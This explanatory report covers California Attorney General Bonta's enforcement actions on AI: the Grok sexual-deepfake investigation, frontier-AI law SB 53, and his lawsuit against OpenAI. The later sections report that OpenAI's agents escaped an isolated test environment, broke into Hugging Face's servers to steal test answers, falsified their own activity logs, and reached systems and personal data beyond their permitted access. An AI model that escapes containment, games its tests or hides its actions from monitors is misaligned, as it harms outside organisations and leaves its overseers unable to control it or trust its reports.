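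Late that evening, xAI announced limits on image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. For example, it said it would refuse requests to put real people in bikinis and would block such images where they were illegal. Bonta's announcement may have affected the timing, but xAI was already under investigation in several countries. xAI had imposed the subscriber-only rule five days earlier, so that rule could not have been a response to his investigation.

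On 16 January Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that it stop conduct he considered illegal. He ordered the company to stop creating or sharing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, to stop helping others do so, and to stop producing sexual images of anyone who was or appeared to be a minor. xAI had five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. Bonta cited four parts of California law:

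- Civil Code section 1708.86 covers sexually explicit deepfakes. AB 621, which took effect two weeks before the letter, extended it to those who help others make or share them.
- Penal Code sections 311 and following cover child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images.
- Penal Code section 647(j)(4) makes it a crime to distribute certain intimate images without consent.
- The Unfair Competition Law would let Bonta seek civil penalties for violations of the other three.

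Sam Dordulian, a former sex crimes prosecutor in Los Angeles, told CalMatters (2026) that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621. But the law probably doesn't apply well to many of the images, because it deals with nudity and sexual conduct, and Grok often showed people in bikinis or underwear. For those images, Bonta might have to argue that the company's practices were unfair or that it misled the public about its safeguards.

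Bonta was not satisfied with xAI's changes. He told Reuters in February that the company had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. His office was still seeking confirmation that the illegal conduct had stopped, a month after the letter set a five-day deadline. He also argued that a company does not "get a pass" on past conduct because it has stopped. A court can impose penalties for past violations even if a company has since changed its product.

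California's investigation was one of several still open in April, The Jerusalem Post reported. By then Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI, which it later renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX warned in its prospectus for investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

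Private plaintiffs also sued. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over explicit images of herself, and three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March. In August SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). The disputes SpaceX described included privacy and patent cases as well as the Grok images, so the figure does not show how much it expected to pay over the images.

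### What a lawsuit would add

The 2025 letters did not legally oblige the companies to do anything. A cease-and-desist letter is not binding by itself either, and xAI faced no automatic fine for failing to satisfy Bonta within five days. But such a letter gives a company notice of the laws it may be breaking, which makes it harder to claim ignorance in court later. A lawsuit forces a company to respond in court and usually to hand over evidence, but the company does not have to change its product until a judge orders it to or it agrees to a settlement.

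On 23 November 2026, Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones and Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence under their states' consumer protection laws. Jones alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for Grok. He points to published instructions in which xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

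Jones also challenges the changes xAI made in January. He argues that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable" and that the company's later claims about its safeguards were misleading, because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Both states allege that Grok can still produce such images, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). SpaceX Super Intelligence said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and that it reports offenders to the police, in a statement quoted in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

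Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, which is also the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law. Both states are seeking court orders against the practices and the return of illegal profits. Neither suit had produced a visible change in Grok by early December, when both were less than two weeks old.

Bonta could probably bring a similar case without much inside information, since Jones and Rayfield drew heavily on news reports. He may be gathering stronger evidence or negotiating a settlement, but he has not explained the delay. He has announced no result from California's investigation since the February interview, which Barmann (2026) overlooked in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* when noting that there had been no update since January. His office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about three months after announcing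 a formal investigation, while the Grok investigation has lasted almost eleven months. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years to file a case, so he has until about the end of 2029 to sue over the first images.

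## What can he do when an AI developer's safety measures fail?

Bonta can ask a court to fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have brought a case under it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and much broader than SB 53. He may also lose the power to enforce SB 53, because several federal proposals would stop states from enforcing such laws.

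### What SB 53 requires

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The earlier bill would have required leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and keep a "kill switch" for their models, according to Mission Local. SB 53 has neither requirement.

The law covers frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. OpenAI's revenue is far above that threshold.

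A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

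The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. The incident reports and the internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily see whether a company has filed them.

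Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be fined for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow its own framework

Under SB 53, the fine depends on how serious the violation was, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Neither a district attorney nor a company that lost data in an AI cyberattack could sue the developer under the law.

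Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the limited scope, arguing that experts do not yet agree on what counts as dangerous behavior and that the law will produce the information legislators need to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly describes the approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which the government then checks. The approach works only if companies have to report the most important events.

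### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

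OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

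Bonta's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any result since.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, because OpenAI wrote the framework's unclear sentence and could then explain what it had meant. A judge might prefer the Midas Project's interpretation, but Bonta would have to litigate one passage for months to win a fine of perhaps $1 million, if the release counted as a single violation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

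### The attack and the investigation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

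At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

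Snow is probably right about most of the law's categories of incident, but one is harder to dismiss. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the state could have argued that the attack was reportable, although it would still have had to show the higher catastrophic risk. The emergency office did not take that view. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that the legislature had not meant AI companies to report all of their security incidents to the state.

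Snow was also speaking only about incident reports. A developer's framework must cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework while testing the agents, Bonta could seek a fine even though no report was due.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, identified OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

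Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack by September, and he served his subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with California law.

### The lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on his claims, but OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened or that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear how many of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, because Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him details of all of them.

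The public nuisance claim concerns the danger to everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively, deliberately removed or omitted the safeguards it builds into released models, and tested the experimental models in an environment with known types of weaknesses. He says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

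A nuisance claim based on one attack on one company would be weak, so the other incidents are important. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several from the complaint. They involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

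Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public. The company had assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta says it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. This is probably the easier claim to prove, because he can compare published statements with internal records and doesn't have to show that a future disaster is likely. OpenAI could respond that its statements were too general to deceive anyone, or that they accurately described its normal practice.

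Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He can now seek the records through the lawsuit.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is common. But a company can't usually defend itself by showing that others did the same thing, and other labs' failures don't affect whether OpenAI's own assurances were true.

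The independent report also leaves Bonta's main questions open. METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or it had responded.

Bonta does not list SB 53 or the MOU among the legal grounds on the front page of the complaint, and he mentions neither in its introduction. He could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his Unfair Competition Law claim under the "unlawful" prong. He probably relied on the older laws partly because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas a judge who finds a nuisance or unfair competition can order a company to change its conduct. OpenAI's lawyers would also have quoted Snow's testimony at once. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies comes close to an SB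 53 claim, and Bonta could ask to add one later if the evidence shows that those policies were part of the published framework.

Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No later filing appears to have become public by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer probably isn't due until mid-December or later.

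### How much OpenAI could have to pay

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the practices at issue. The table gives the maximum penalties under several ways of counting violations. The number of people in its third row is invented for illustration.

| Law | What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
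|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law | Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Unfair Competition Law | Each person who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million | $2.5 billion |
| SB 53 | Each loss of control, if each one broke OpenAI's framework | 80 | $80 million |

SB 53's maximum is 400 times as high for each violation, but the outcome in the last row is very unlikely. Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework each time, and a judge could treat 80 incidents with the same cause as one continuing violation, which would limit the fine to $1 million.

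A $200,000 fine would not change how OpenAI tests its models, but an injunction might, for example by requiring constant human monitoring of risky experiments or regular outside audits. The judge would have to write an order specific enough to enforce, which is difficult when testing methods change every few months. Disgorgement could be expensive for OpenAI, but the agents ran on experimental models that the company was not selling, so Bonta may struggle to show which profits came from unsafe testing.

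### Federal limits on state AI laws

Bonta has spent much of the past two years opposing preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Bonta opposed it, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That November he and 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a similar provision proposed for the annual defense bill, and Congress left it out.

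The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had asked whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services, which it has some power to protect from state rules. In December 2025 Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI. He called the inquiry "a dangerous overreach" in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

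The same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

The most serious proposal of 2026 was a draft House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Released on 4 June, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and the leading labs would be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State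 Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

There is a good case for a single national rule. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and New York and Illinois have already adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, so developers may soon face several sets of definitions and deadlines. California's choices also affect people in other states, who can't vote there. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Mission Local that the "better way to regulate it is at the federal level", through a new AI safety institute. A federal law could also be stricter than California's. The June draft's twice-yearly audits go beyond anything in SB 53.

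Bonta argues that states are often the first to receive consumers' complaints and can respond faster to new technology. The events of 2026 support his point about speed, because Congress had passed no comprehensive law four months after the attack became public. They reflect less well on California's frontier law, since the state's emergency office concluded that the attack was not reportable. His argument is strongest against proposals like the 2025 ban, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

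SB 53 is the tool he would be most likely to lose. It plainly targets the development of AI models, so the June draft would suspend it for three years and, during that time, might prevent him from penalizing earlier violations. California's law on disclosing training data would be at risk too. The draft would probably not affect the state's rules on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes, which deal with how people use AI products, but the broader ban proposed in 2025 could have affected them.

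The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business, so a ban on laws "targeting" AI development would probably not affect them. OpenAI could still argue that a court order telling it how to test its models amounts to state regulation of AI development. Bonta's powers over the OpenAI Foundation look safer, because they come from charity law and an agreement OpenAI signed.
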